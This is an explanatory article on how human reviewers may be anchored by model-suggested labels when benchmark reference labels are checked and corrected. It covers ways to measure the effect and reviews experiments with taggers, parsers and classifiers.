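# Anchoring of human reviewers on model-suggested labels when datasets are relabeled

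## What does it mean for a reviewer to be anchored on a model's label?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Each item pairs an input, such as a question or an image, with an answer that counts as correct. This answer is the reference label, also called the gold label or the key. A model earns a point when its answer matches the reference label, so if the label is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no point.

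Wrong reference labels are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (doodles). The estimate is a lower bound because people checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged. Datasets written by experts can also contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI, and according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them.

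The causes of label errors are mostly mundane. Some are authors' mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference solution with correct algebra and an arithmetic error in the last line. Other errors are inherited from earlier benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks that reused its labels as if they were correct. It also lists items that never had a single best answer. Models can introduce errors too. MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute medical risk scores from patient notes, used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 27% of the benchmark's test labels are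 likely wrong or impossible to compute. It proposes treating a reference label as an estimate of the answer a conscientious physician would give, which seems the right way to think about reference labels in general.

Relabeling means correcting the reference labels in an existing dataset. Ideally, experts would answer every item afresh, but almost nobody can pay for that. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Ansari and colleagues wanted to audit all 70 challenges in CritPt, a research-level physics benchmark, but had the people and expertise for only 56. Ye and colleagues similarly note that GPU hours can be scaled up but physician hours cannot.

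Researchers first run one or more models over the benchmark, then send people only the flagged items, those on which a model's answer conflicts with the reference label. Northcutt and colleagues' filter often cut the number of examples needing human review by as much as 90%. Epoch AI worked in a similar way. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow.

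A flag means only that a label may be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged a question when at least half the models chose the same non-reference answer. An AI checker with access to authoritative sources then found the reference label wrong in 23.8% of the flagged questions it examined and correct in 65.4%.

### One item, from flag to verdict

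Ansari and colleagues audited a physics item from the PRISM-Physics benchmark that asks how many nanoseconds an electron takes to travel from a source to a detector. The options are 330, 66 and 33. The reference label is 33, but the question gives no distance, speed or clock reading.

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered that the problem didn't give enough information to determine the time or single out an option. The benchmark's automatic grader compared this with "33 ns" and marked it wrong, so the question was flagged. A physics doctoral student then saw the problem, the reference solution, the model's response, and a preliminary review written by an AI. The student could choose "benchmark error" (the question or its reference solution is defective), "grader error" (the model was right and the grader missed it), or "model error" (the model was wrong). The student chose benchmark error,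 with the note "Not enough information is given in the problem," and the question was removed from the test set.

That verdict is surely right, and any reader can confirm it. Presumably the benchmark omits a figure or an earlier part of the exercise. But reviewers used the same screen for much harder items, and it can steer them at several points.

The steering starts before the reviewer reads anything, because only rejected answers reach the queue and a reviewer who knows this already expects something to be wrong. For the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the queue held only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, with up to five attempts per question. Such consistent failure by a strong model might point to a bad reference label, but it might equally point to a hard question. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, lists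 four possible reasons why nearly all models miss an item: real difficulty, ambiguous wording, a defensible alternative and a faulty reference label.

The order of reading also matters, because a reviewer who sees two finished answers before attempting the problem ends up choosing between them rather than solving it. Ansari and colleagues required experts working on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

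Both answers on the screen carry some authority. The reference label comes from a published dataset and often has a worked solution behind it. The model's response is a complete and usually fluent derivation, and following a derivation is easier than noticing an assumption it skipped. The AI-written preliminary review looks like a second opinion, but it may not be independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on a multiple-choice test with images and found that when two of them were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% expected by chance.

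The last factor is which answers reviewers can choose. Northcutt and colleagues let workers choose the given label, the algorithm's label, both or neither. Other designs offer less choice. *ECCV Caption* (2022), a correction of an image-caption dataset, discusses the bias that arises when people see only the candidate labels that models have judged correct, because they never review a good label that the models missed.

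None of this mattered on the electron question, but it could matter on a question about a mass on a spring. The mass moves against friction, and the question asks whether it can ever return to its equilibrium position more quickly with friction below a certain value r₀ than with friction at r₀. The reference label is no, and the model answered yes. Both are defensible, because with less friction the mass can reach equilibrium sooner but then overshoots, while friction at the critical value r₀ brings it to rest fastest without overshooting. The reviewer, a student, sided with the model and added that the question perhaps meant "without overshoot". The student would quite possibly have answered yes after seeing only the question, but nobody knows, because the student gave an opinion only after reading the model's.

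These are judgement calls, and reviewers sometimes disagree. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers in this part of the audit and gave different verdicts on 56.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring happens when a value people have already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

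Any movement towards the wheel's number was a mistake because the number was random, but a model's label may well be right, so a reviewer who moves towards it may be behaving sensibly. In labeling, then, anchoring is best defined as the rise in agreement with a label caused by seeing it, whether or not this leads to errors. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Annotators chose the proposed class 73.77% of the time on average when they did not know which class the proposal favoured, and 78.64% of the time when they could see the proposal. The photographs were the same in both cases, so the increase of about five points came from seeing the proposal.

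The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task where this could happen, in which people check emissions figures that an AI has supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Someone shows automation bias if they accept a wrong figure without looking at the table because it came from a system they think is probably reliable. The bias can also occur with no label on the screen, as when an annotator skips an object in a photograph because the software drew no box around it. Anchoring cannot explain that mistake, since there was no label to anchor on.

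Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias and anchoring in one experiment. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate, which the team counted as automation bias. They measured anchoring by how much weight experts gave the AI's number in their final estimate, and found it was nearly as much as they gave their own first number. The anchoring measure includes movement towards good advice as well as bad. The AI's help improved performance overall in the experiment.

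Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not the belief came from a model. In labeling, the typical case is a reviewer who suspects from the flag that the reference label is wrong, searches until a source agrees with the model, and stops there. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Confirmation bias*. Their participants read long answers by GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then checked the answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias would produce that pattern, but an honest search might too, if a wrong answer gets most of its details right.

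Writers on labeling use these terms inconsistently, so what an experiment compared is a better guide than the name given to the effect. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* calls the rise in agreement on CIFAR-10 the "default effect". In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison, with and without a proposed class, and call the result confirmation bias. They found it clearly in some image datasets and weakly or not at all in KITTI, a set of street scenes. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) uses "anchoring effect" for the risk that a suggestion sways an annotator. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) uses anchoring to mean nearly the reverse, an annotator's refusal to give up their own initial judgement. Rosbach and colleagues note that some researchers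 treat anchoring as one aspect of automation bias.

### One suggestion or two rival labels

Most research on suggested labels concerns pre-annotation, in which a machine labels new data and people edit those labels instead of starting from scratch. Beck and colleagues write that this can turn weeks of annotation into days. The person sees one suggestion, and if it is wrong and they don't correct it, a wrong label enters a new dataset.

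A reviewer who relabels a dataset may see both the reference label and the model's label, and can be anchored on either. A reviewer who leans towards the reference label leaves real errors in place, so models keep losing points for correct answers, while one who leans towards the model's label changes or removes benchmark items to suit the model. Ye and colleagues guarded against both. The AI agents that recomputed each MedCalc-Bench score did not see the original label, and the physicians who then worked out 50 disputed scores themselves saw neither label. *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical exam questions, instead deliberately favoured the reference label. One AI auditor flagged suspect labels, and a second AI reviewer had instructions to defend them. Of 136 flags, 125 still stood after the second review and now await clinicians.

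The two pulls need not cancel out. Reviewers in 2021 were weighing a human label against the guess of an ordinary image or text classifier. Reviewers in 2026 are often weighing it against a model that may know the subject better than the person who wrote the question, and deferring to such a model will frequently give the right answer. An outside observer then can't tell good judgement from anchoring. Ansari and colleagues had doctoral students review 250 rejected answers, and the final verdicts attributed 12 of the rejections to model error. Some of the other verdicts are beyond dispute. For example, one grader had rejected P/(3√6) when the reference solution gave √6P/18, the same quantity. The audit attributed 95 rejections to grader error and the remaining 143 to faults in the benchmark itself. The reviewers reached those 143 verdicts with the model's response on the screen. GPT-5.6-Sol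 may have been right nearly every time, but seeing its responses may also have swayed the reviewers in its favour.

When an expert upholds the model against the reference label, how much we learn depends on how often that expert would also have upheld the model when it was wrong. An expert who upheld the model on every item would add no information. As an invented example, suppose the model is right on half the flagged items, and an expert who can't see its answer agrees with it on 90% of the items it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. When this expert sides with the model, the model is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the expert sees the model's answer, and agreement rises to 95% where the model is right and 50% where it is wrong. The second figure, the share of wrong suggested labels that a reviewer accepts, is the undercorrection rate. A verdict for the model is now correct about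 66% of the time. If the model is right on only a quarter of the flagged items, that falls to 39%, and most of the "corrections" put a wrong label into the benchmark.

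## How can anchoring be told apart from agreeing with a model that is right?

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of the labels that a model suggests, and the model is right 90% of the time. The reviewer may be a careful expert who accepts every correct label and rejects every wrong one, or someone who clicks "accept" nine times out of ten without reading. The acceptance rate can't distinguish the two, because a careful reviewer would also accept most of a good model's labels. They differ in what they would have answered without the suggestions.

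So the anchoring effect is a difference between two rates:

anchoring effect = (rate at which people give a label after seeing it) − (rate at which comparable people give the same label without seeing it)

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, put the same idea in the notation of causal inference. Each case *i* has two potential decisions, D*ᵢ*(1) if the person sees the recommendation and D*ᵢ*(0) if not. Only one of them happens, so nobody can observe the recommendation's effect on a single case. But if recommendations are randomly assigned to cases, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their decision rates gives the average effect.

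An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' bail decisions with and without a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula. At each hearing, the judge either demanded cash bail or released the arrested person without a deposit. The formula produced a recommendation for every hearing, but judges received it only in a randomly chosen subset. Their decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they didn't. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is a much smaller effect than the 75.5% match rate alone might suggest.

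This calculation doesn't use the right answer, which is convenient in relabeling because the right answer is in dispute. But without the right answer, we can't tell from the effect alone whether the suggestion helped or harmed.

### Undercorrection, overcorrection and accuracy

To see harm, somebody has to know which suggestions were wrong. Each decision then falls into one of four cells, here in the notation that Beck and colleagues used for their emissions tables:

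| | Suggested label is right | Suggested label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | C_C | I_U (undercorrection) |
| Reviewer rejects it | C_O (overcorrection) | I_C |
| Total | C | I |

The three measures follow from the cells:

- undercorrection rate = I_U / I
- overcorrection rate = C_O / C
- accuracy = (C_C + I_C) / (C + I)

Suppose a model suggests 100 labels, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a reviewer rejects 9 of the right ones and accepts 4 of the wrong ones. The overcorrection rate is 10%, the undercorrection rate is 40%, and accuracy is (81 + 6) / 100 = 87%. A reviewer who accepted every label unread would score 90%. Accuracy depends heavily on how good the suggestions were, so it is a poor measure of how well the reviewer checked them. This calculation also counts a rejected wrong label as a success even if the reviewer replaces it with another wrong one.

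Research on AI advice uses different names for the two errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is therefore the same error as undercorrection.

Some reviewers who accept a model's wrong label would have made the same mistake without seeing it, so an undercorrection rate of 40% does not mean that anchoring caused 40% of reviewers to go wrong. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared language models with students on 3,202 four-option multiple-choice questions. When a model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most popular wrong option between about half and 59% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Expert reviewers are not students, but they presumably also make mistakes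 on the hard items in a benchmark. If 30% of people would choose a certain wrong option on their own, and 50% choose it after a model suggests it, the undercorrection rate is 50% and the anchoring effect is 20 percentage points.

A study should do the subtraction separately for right and wrong suggestions and report both results. For the hypothetical expert at the end of the last section, anchoring raises agreement with right suggestions by 5 points and with wrong suggestions by 40 points.

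Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that accepting a model's error isn't always a lapse. They point to experiments in which people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed it too much. Both results can occur when people can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong but know that it is usually more accurate than they are. They then do best by deferring, and will accept some errors as a result. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when one's own answer was different, and compare it with what an ideal reasoner would do with the same information.

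This is a fair point about decisions, but it matters less in relabeling, because a reviewer who defers to the model, even sensibly, adds no independent evidence that the model was right.

### Four ways to make the comparison

| Design | Does it give the anchoring effect? | Does it give the undercorrection rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to a suggestion or none | Yes | Only if the right answers are known |
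| Planted wrong suggestions, with no blind group | No | Yes |
| Same people, without and then with suggestions | Yes, mixed with the effect of a second look | Only if the right answers are known |
| Two models' suggestions on the same items | Only in part, and only where the models differ | Only if the right answers are known |

Random assignment is the cleanest design. Researchers can randomize which items come with suggestions, as in the bail study, or which reviewers see them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gave the same 200 quotes to separate groups of crowdworkers, one of which saw no suggestions. When one reviewer labels items both with and without suggestions, habits picked up on the assisted items may carry over to the others. Separate groups avoid this problem but require more reviewers, which is difficult when the reviewers must be experts such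 as physicists.

Researchers can plant wrong suggestions, so that they know the right answers and can test which kinds of error reviewers accept. Beck and colleagues did this with errors modeled on ones a language model had made. But they had no group working without suggestions, as they acknowledge, so they couldn't tell how many of the accepted errors people would have made on their own. Reviewers may also become more wary if the planted error rate is far above the model's real one.

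Having the same people answer before and after seeing the model's advice removes differences between people from the comparison, and it lets researchers count how often people switch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measuring how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice. Together, these measures come close to showing whether a reviewer follows the model only when it is right.

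Looking at an item a second time can also change a reviewer's answer. In *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing e-commerce tasks, an automatic judge decided whether each agent had solved its task, and six volunteers checked 100 of these verdicts. Three volunteers assessed each run blind, and the interface locked their answers before showing them the judge's verdict and reasons. The blind majority matched the judge on 76 of the 100 runs. After the reveal, volunteers marked "agree" in 84% of their 300 responses. Some of that rise may be anchoring, and some may be volunteers noticing a mistake that the judge's reasons pointed out. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the first counts majority votes and the second counts individual responses. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the blind comparison as the main result. There may also be a bias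 in the other direction, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, and would have been easier to sway if they had seen the label first.

Researchers can also do without a blind group by showing different people different models' suggestions for the same items. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) did this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* with two parsers, programs that analyze the grammar of sentences. If people accepted labels only because they were right, the finished labels would be the same whichever model's suggestions they saw, so a gap between the groups' labels shows that the suggestions mattered. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Where the models differ, it combines the first group's pull towards its model's label with the second group's pull away from that label, and where the models agree, there is no gap, however strongly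 both groups were anchored.

### Why agreement between annotators misleads

Many dataset papers offer a different number as proof of quality, the rate at which their annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement includes luck, so they usually report Cohen's kappa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each chose labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators.

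The correction for chance agreement can be large. In the RITE check, the volunteers' majority and the automatic judge agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.318. The volunteers passed 89 of the 100 runs and the judge passed 69, so two raters passing runs at random at those rates would have agreed about 65% of the time. When one label dominates, chance agreement is high, so raw agreement can be high while kappa is low. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports 95% agreement with only a moderate kappa, and recommends always giving both.

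Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement between two annotators who copied the same source. An invented example shows how much that matters. There are four equally common labels, and two annotators and a model are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. When they err, they are equally likely to choose any of the three wrong labels.

Working alone, both annotators are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and make the same mistake on another 3 × (0.2/3)² ≈ 1.3%, so they agree on 65.3%. Chance agreement is 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 25%, so kappa is (0.653 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.54.

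Now both annotators see the model's label, and each copies it on a random half of the items. On a quarter of the items both copy, so they always agree. On the other three-quarters at least one answers independently, and the chance of a match is still 65%, because the model's label is as likely to match an annotator's as another annotator's would be. Agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.653 = 74%, and kappa rises to 0.65. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, reliability has gone from "moderate" (0.41–0.60) to "substantial" (0.61–0.80).

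Each annotator is still right 80% of the time, because a copied label is right as often as the annotator's own. But each matches 53% of the model's wrong labels, compared with 7% when working blind. Over all items, anchoring raises agreement with the model by 17 points.

Real annotators show the same pattern. Berzak and colleagues cite an early experiment from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text marked up for grammar. Annotators who tagged words from scratch agreed on 92.8% of tags, while those who corrected a program's output agreed on 96.5%. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, 8% of the labels GPT-4 suggested were applied by all five crowdworkers on a quote when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance.

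Nor does steady agreement rule anchoring out. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, built a benchmark of hateful posts that combine images and text. Their annotators saw models' labels for the text alone and the image alone before labeling the pair. To check for anchoring, the same annotators then labeled 500 fresh posts without these hints. Kappa was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the effect was negligible. But kappa compares annotators with each other, and the question is whether their labels moved towards the models'. In the invented example above, a rise of about 0.02 in kappa is what one gets if each annotator copies one label in five, which is enough to raise acceptance of wrong labels from 7% to 25%. If only one of the two annotators copies, kappa doesn't move at all. (After the team discarded posts on which annotators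 lacked consensus, kappa was 0.94 in both conditions, which is what discarding disagreements does.)

A better check is to compare annotators who saw suggestions with annotators who didn't. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that these mixed pairs agreed as often as two unaided annotators did. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because the invented annotators would pass the same test. Their mixed pairs agree 65% of the time, the same as their unaided pairs, even though the assisted annotator copied half the labels. The test can reveal suggestions that pull people towards labels no human would choose, but it can miss anchoring on a model whose mistakes look human.

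### What to ask when "humans verified" the labels

Human validation covers very different procedures. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), reviewers checked every tag that a model had proposed for 257 papers and looked for missing ones, producing a "human-validated corpus". This process can't show how many of the accepted tags the reviewers would have chosen without seeing the model's suggestions. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly-detection assistants, reports that experts agreed with 93.8% of an AI judge's scores. The experts saw each score and the judge's explanation, then answered yes or no. To limit anchoring, the team kept these experts separate from those who had refined the questions. This guards against attachment to the reference answers, but not against anchoring on the judge's score.

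By contrast, the person who audited 420 items for *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, labeled them without seeing the automatic scores and reconciled disagreements afterwards. Agreement was 89.8%, which is lower than 93.8% but better evidence because the auditor could not have copied the scores.

A paper can separate anchoring from agreement with a correct model by giving a random share of the items to comparable reviewers who answer before seeing anything from the model. It should report how often they match the model's label, alongside the same rate for reviewers who saw the label. For a relabeled benchmark, both groups of items should come from the flagged items. If the paper also gives an undercorrection rate, that rate will be too low if reviewers who saw the suggestions also settled the right answers, because they will tend to count the errors they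 accepted as correct.

The blind share also has to be large enough to detect an effect. Even with about 1,900 hearings, the bail study had a standard error of two points. With similar agreement rates, the standard error would be about nine points with 50 items in each group and about three with 500. At nine points, an effect the size of the one on the judges would be indistinguishable from noise.

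## What did experiments with taggers, parsers and classifiers find?

Having people correct a machine's labels became standard practice with the Penn Treebank project, which began in 1989 and covered more than 4.5 million words of American English. A tagger, a program that assigns each word a part of speech, labeled the text first, and people then corrected its output. Most of the taggers, parsers and classifiers in this section are now obsolete, but experiments with them first established that suggested labels influence the people who check them.

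In 1993 Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz reported the experiment behind the Penn Treebank's decision to have annotators correct a tagger's output rather than tag by hand. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand and then corrected the tagger's output on four more. Tagging by hand took 44 minutes per 1,000 words and correcting took 20. When correcting, annotators agreed with one another more often and made fewer errors (4.0% of words against 5.4%), even though the tagger's output was wrong on 9.6% of words. Teams building similar collections for German, French and Arabic later worked the same way.

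The gain in speed is too large to doubt, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. The annotators had trained for fifteen hours on correcting and only six on tagging by hand. They also did all the hand tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. The reference labels came from the Brown Corpus, an older tagged collection that had also been used to train the tagger, according to Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*. Marcus and colleagues checked the reference labels carefully by hand, but where a word could reasonably take either of two tags, the tagger and the reference labels would probably still tend to agree.

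Fort and Sagot tested how accurate a tagger has to be to help annotators. They trained eight versions of one tagger on 10 to 37,990 sentences of the Penn Treebank, with resulting accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and two annotators corrected the output. Only the least accurate version slowed the work down significantly. A version trained on 50 sentences, with an accuracy of 81.6%, saved about as much time as the best one.

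The effect on accuracy depended on the annotator. The weaker annotator improved from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best tagger, and slightly with the 81.6% tagger. The stronger annotator's accuracy barely changed with the best tagger (98.4% alone, 98.2% with it) but dropped from 98.1% to 95.8% with the 81.6% tagger. The errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration.

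The kind of mistake changed too. Working alone, the stronger annotator made scattered errors. With the best tagger's output on the screen, the number of errors hardly changed, but they became more systematic and more of them matched the tagger's. The typical one was calling a past participle an adjective, as the tagger often did. This is only an observation about two people, on samples of 25 sentences that they had already tagged by hand. The syntax of *BioInfer*, a corpus of biomedical sentences, was marked up by hand, partly to keep out a parser's systematic errors and partly because parsers did badly on such text.

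### Three answer keys for the same 360 sentences

Berzak and colleagues measured how much such errors can distort a benchmark. They worked mainly with parsers, which attach each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head, and name the relation between the two. In "you need help", "help" depends on "need" and is its direct object. The labeled attachment score is the percentage of words, excluding punctuation, for which both the head and the relation are right. If a parser attaches "help" to "need" but treats it as a verb, as in "you need (to) help", the word counts as an error because the relation is wrong.

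The annotators were five MIT students who had trained for two months and then spent five months marking up English written by learners. Each had annotated about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many. The test used 360 sentences from learners' essays, and for each one Berzak and colleagues randomly assigned students to four roles. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, a second corrected that student's work, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers didn't know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's. The template had a mark beside every word so that they couldn't approve a label by overlooking it.

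This produced three complete answer keys for the same sentences, and Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each one.

| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo's labeled attachment score | RBG's labeled attachment score |
|---|---|---|
| a person's annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers score almost the same on the human-based key. On each of the other two keys, the parser that supplied the draft scores higher, Turbo by 4.3 points and RBG by about 3.5, so choosing a parser by its score on either key would mean choosing the one that made the draft.

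Turbo scores 6.87 points higher on the key made from its own output than on the human-based key. Of that gain, 2.13 points are shared, meaning that Turbo also gains them on the key made from RBG's output, because the two parsers often give the same analysis where a human gives another, and reviewers of RBG's output approved many of those analyses. The other 4.74 points are specific to Turbo and come from reviewers approving analyses that Turbo had produced and RBG hadn't. RBG's gain of 5.82 points splits into 2.81 shared and 3.01 specific. Although neither parser had improved, their error rates were on average more than a third lower on their own keys than on the human-based key.

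The parser-specific part is hard to explain without anchoring, since reviewers were randomly assigned a parser's output. The shared part is more ambiguous because the human-based key also began as a fellow student's draft, and some of that student's mistakes probably survived the review. Parsers would then have lost points for correct answers when scored against that key.

To help settle this, the fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence before, ranked the competing labels wherever the three keys differed on a word. The labels appeared in random order and without their sources. Students in this role preferred the human-based label to the Turbo-based one in about 64% of disagreements over parts of speech, 64% over heads and 62% over relations. Against the RBG-based key, the figures were 57%, 61% and 58%, though the part-of-speech result was not statistically significant. So the keys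 that started from a parser were somewhat worse, even after human review.

Nearly all of the loss in label quality came from labels that only one parser had suggested. When a reviewer had approved such a label and it differed from the human-based one, judges preferred the human-based label 74% to 85% of the time, depending on the parser and the kind of label. When both parsers had suggested the approved label, judges preferred the human-based label 52% of the time for both parts of speech and relations, and 58% of the time for heads.

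The shared part can still inflate the parser's score despite the near-even split. If two labels are equally defensible and reviewers tend to keep the parser's, the answer key describes English just as well, but the parser gets points it might not have earned otherwise. The same would happen in a relabeled benchmark with many ambiguous items.

Berzak and colleagues concluded that people should review labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. This relies on the parsers making different mistakes. Turbo and RBG were good candidates because they used different training algorithms and features and gave the same head and relation for only 87% of words. The rule would be riskier with the models used to dispute benchmark labels in 2026, since these often choose the same wrong answer.

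In a second experiment, two students independently annotated each of 300 Penn Treebank sentences from scratch, and two others each corrected one of the versions. The final versions agreed on 95.65% of part-of-speech tags. By then, automatic taggers had matched the treebank's own tags more than 97% of the time for over a decade, so they agreed with the treebank more often than two well-trained people agreed with each other. Taggers may have learned the treebank's conventions very thoroughly. But the treebank's tags started out as a tagger's output, so some of the taggers' agreement with it may be left over from those drafts. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

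### Evidence that suggestions do no harm

Other teams have found that pre-annotation saves time without lowering quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) tested this carefully before marking up two million words of Czech for syntax, to decide whether to start from a parser's output. They prepared eight texts of 1,250 words. Two of the four annotators worked on each text from scratch, the other two corrected the parser's output, and nobody saw the same text twice. The people who set the guidelines then compared all four versions and resolved the differences to produce the reference labels.

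Without any other aids, annotators who corrected the parser's output reached a labeled attachment score of 95.0, and those who worked from scratch reached 94.5, a difference well within the margin of error. When annotators also had automatic consistency checks, an existing annotation of the sentences' meaning, or both, those who corrected the parser scored between 1.4 points higher and 0.2 points lower than those who worked from scratch. Working from scratch took nearly 1.7 times as long.

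Half of the versions behind the reference labels started from the parser's output, which could have biased the labels toward the parser. However, if both assisted annotators accepted a parser error, it would still come up for discussion unless both unaided annotators had made it too. A bigger gap is that Mikulová and colleagues compared how many errors each group made but did not check whether the assisted group's errors came from the parser. They published every individual annotation, so somebody could still check.

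Studies of medical text have reached similar conclusions. *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2012) used dictionaries of medical terms to mark diagnoses, signs and symptoms in 1,655 clinical notes and 900 trial announcements before people annotated them. This saved annotators between 2.89% and 29.1% of the time per marked term. Their agreement with one another and their performance did not fall, and the team concluded that the method introduced no bias. *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2014) studied the same question in 1,400 trial announcements. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which covers the removal of patients' identities from 2,100 pathology reports, pre-annotation was also faster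 with little difference in quality, although the team warned that a different tool might have done harm. There is at least one exception. The error analysis for *SemClinBr*, a corpus of Portuguese clinical notes, found that the software suggesting labels had helped to spread inconsistencies.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* counts the 2014 study by Lingren and colleagues, along with Fort and Sagot's, among those that found no measurable bias in experts. But Fort and Sagot wrote that biases do appear and that annotators should be told about them.

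The German study tested 21 social science students, all beginners, who had to decide whether a tweet supported, opposed or neutrally mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or was unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a classifier trained on 200 tweets that experts had labeled, and seven saw suggestions from a classifier that was repeatedly retrained on their own answers. Each student's work included 60 of the expert-labeled tweets. The students without suggestions labeled 71% of these correctly, compared with 91% in the second group and 83% in the third.

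These gains are large, but the 60 tweets came from the same 200 that had trained the classifier. Its suggestions were right on 97% of them in the second group, whereas its accuracy on expert-labeled tweets held back from training was only 68%. The comparison shows that beginners do better when the suggestions are nearly always right, but it provides little evidence about how they handle wrong ones.

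The evidence on wrong suggestions comes from the students' many corrections. In the second group, students changed 99 suggestions from "comment" (a neutral mention) to "unrelated", and 88 from "comment" to support or opposition. They accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they weren't becoming more trusting. The researchers discarded the work of one student in the third group, who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion.

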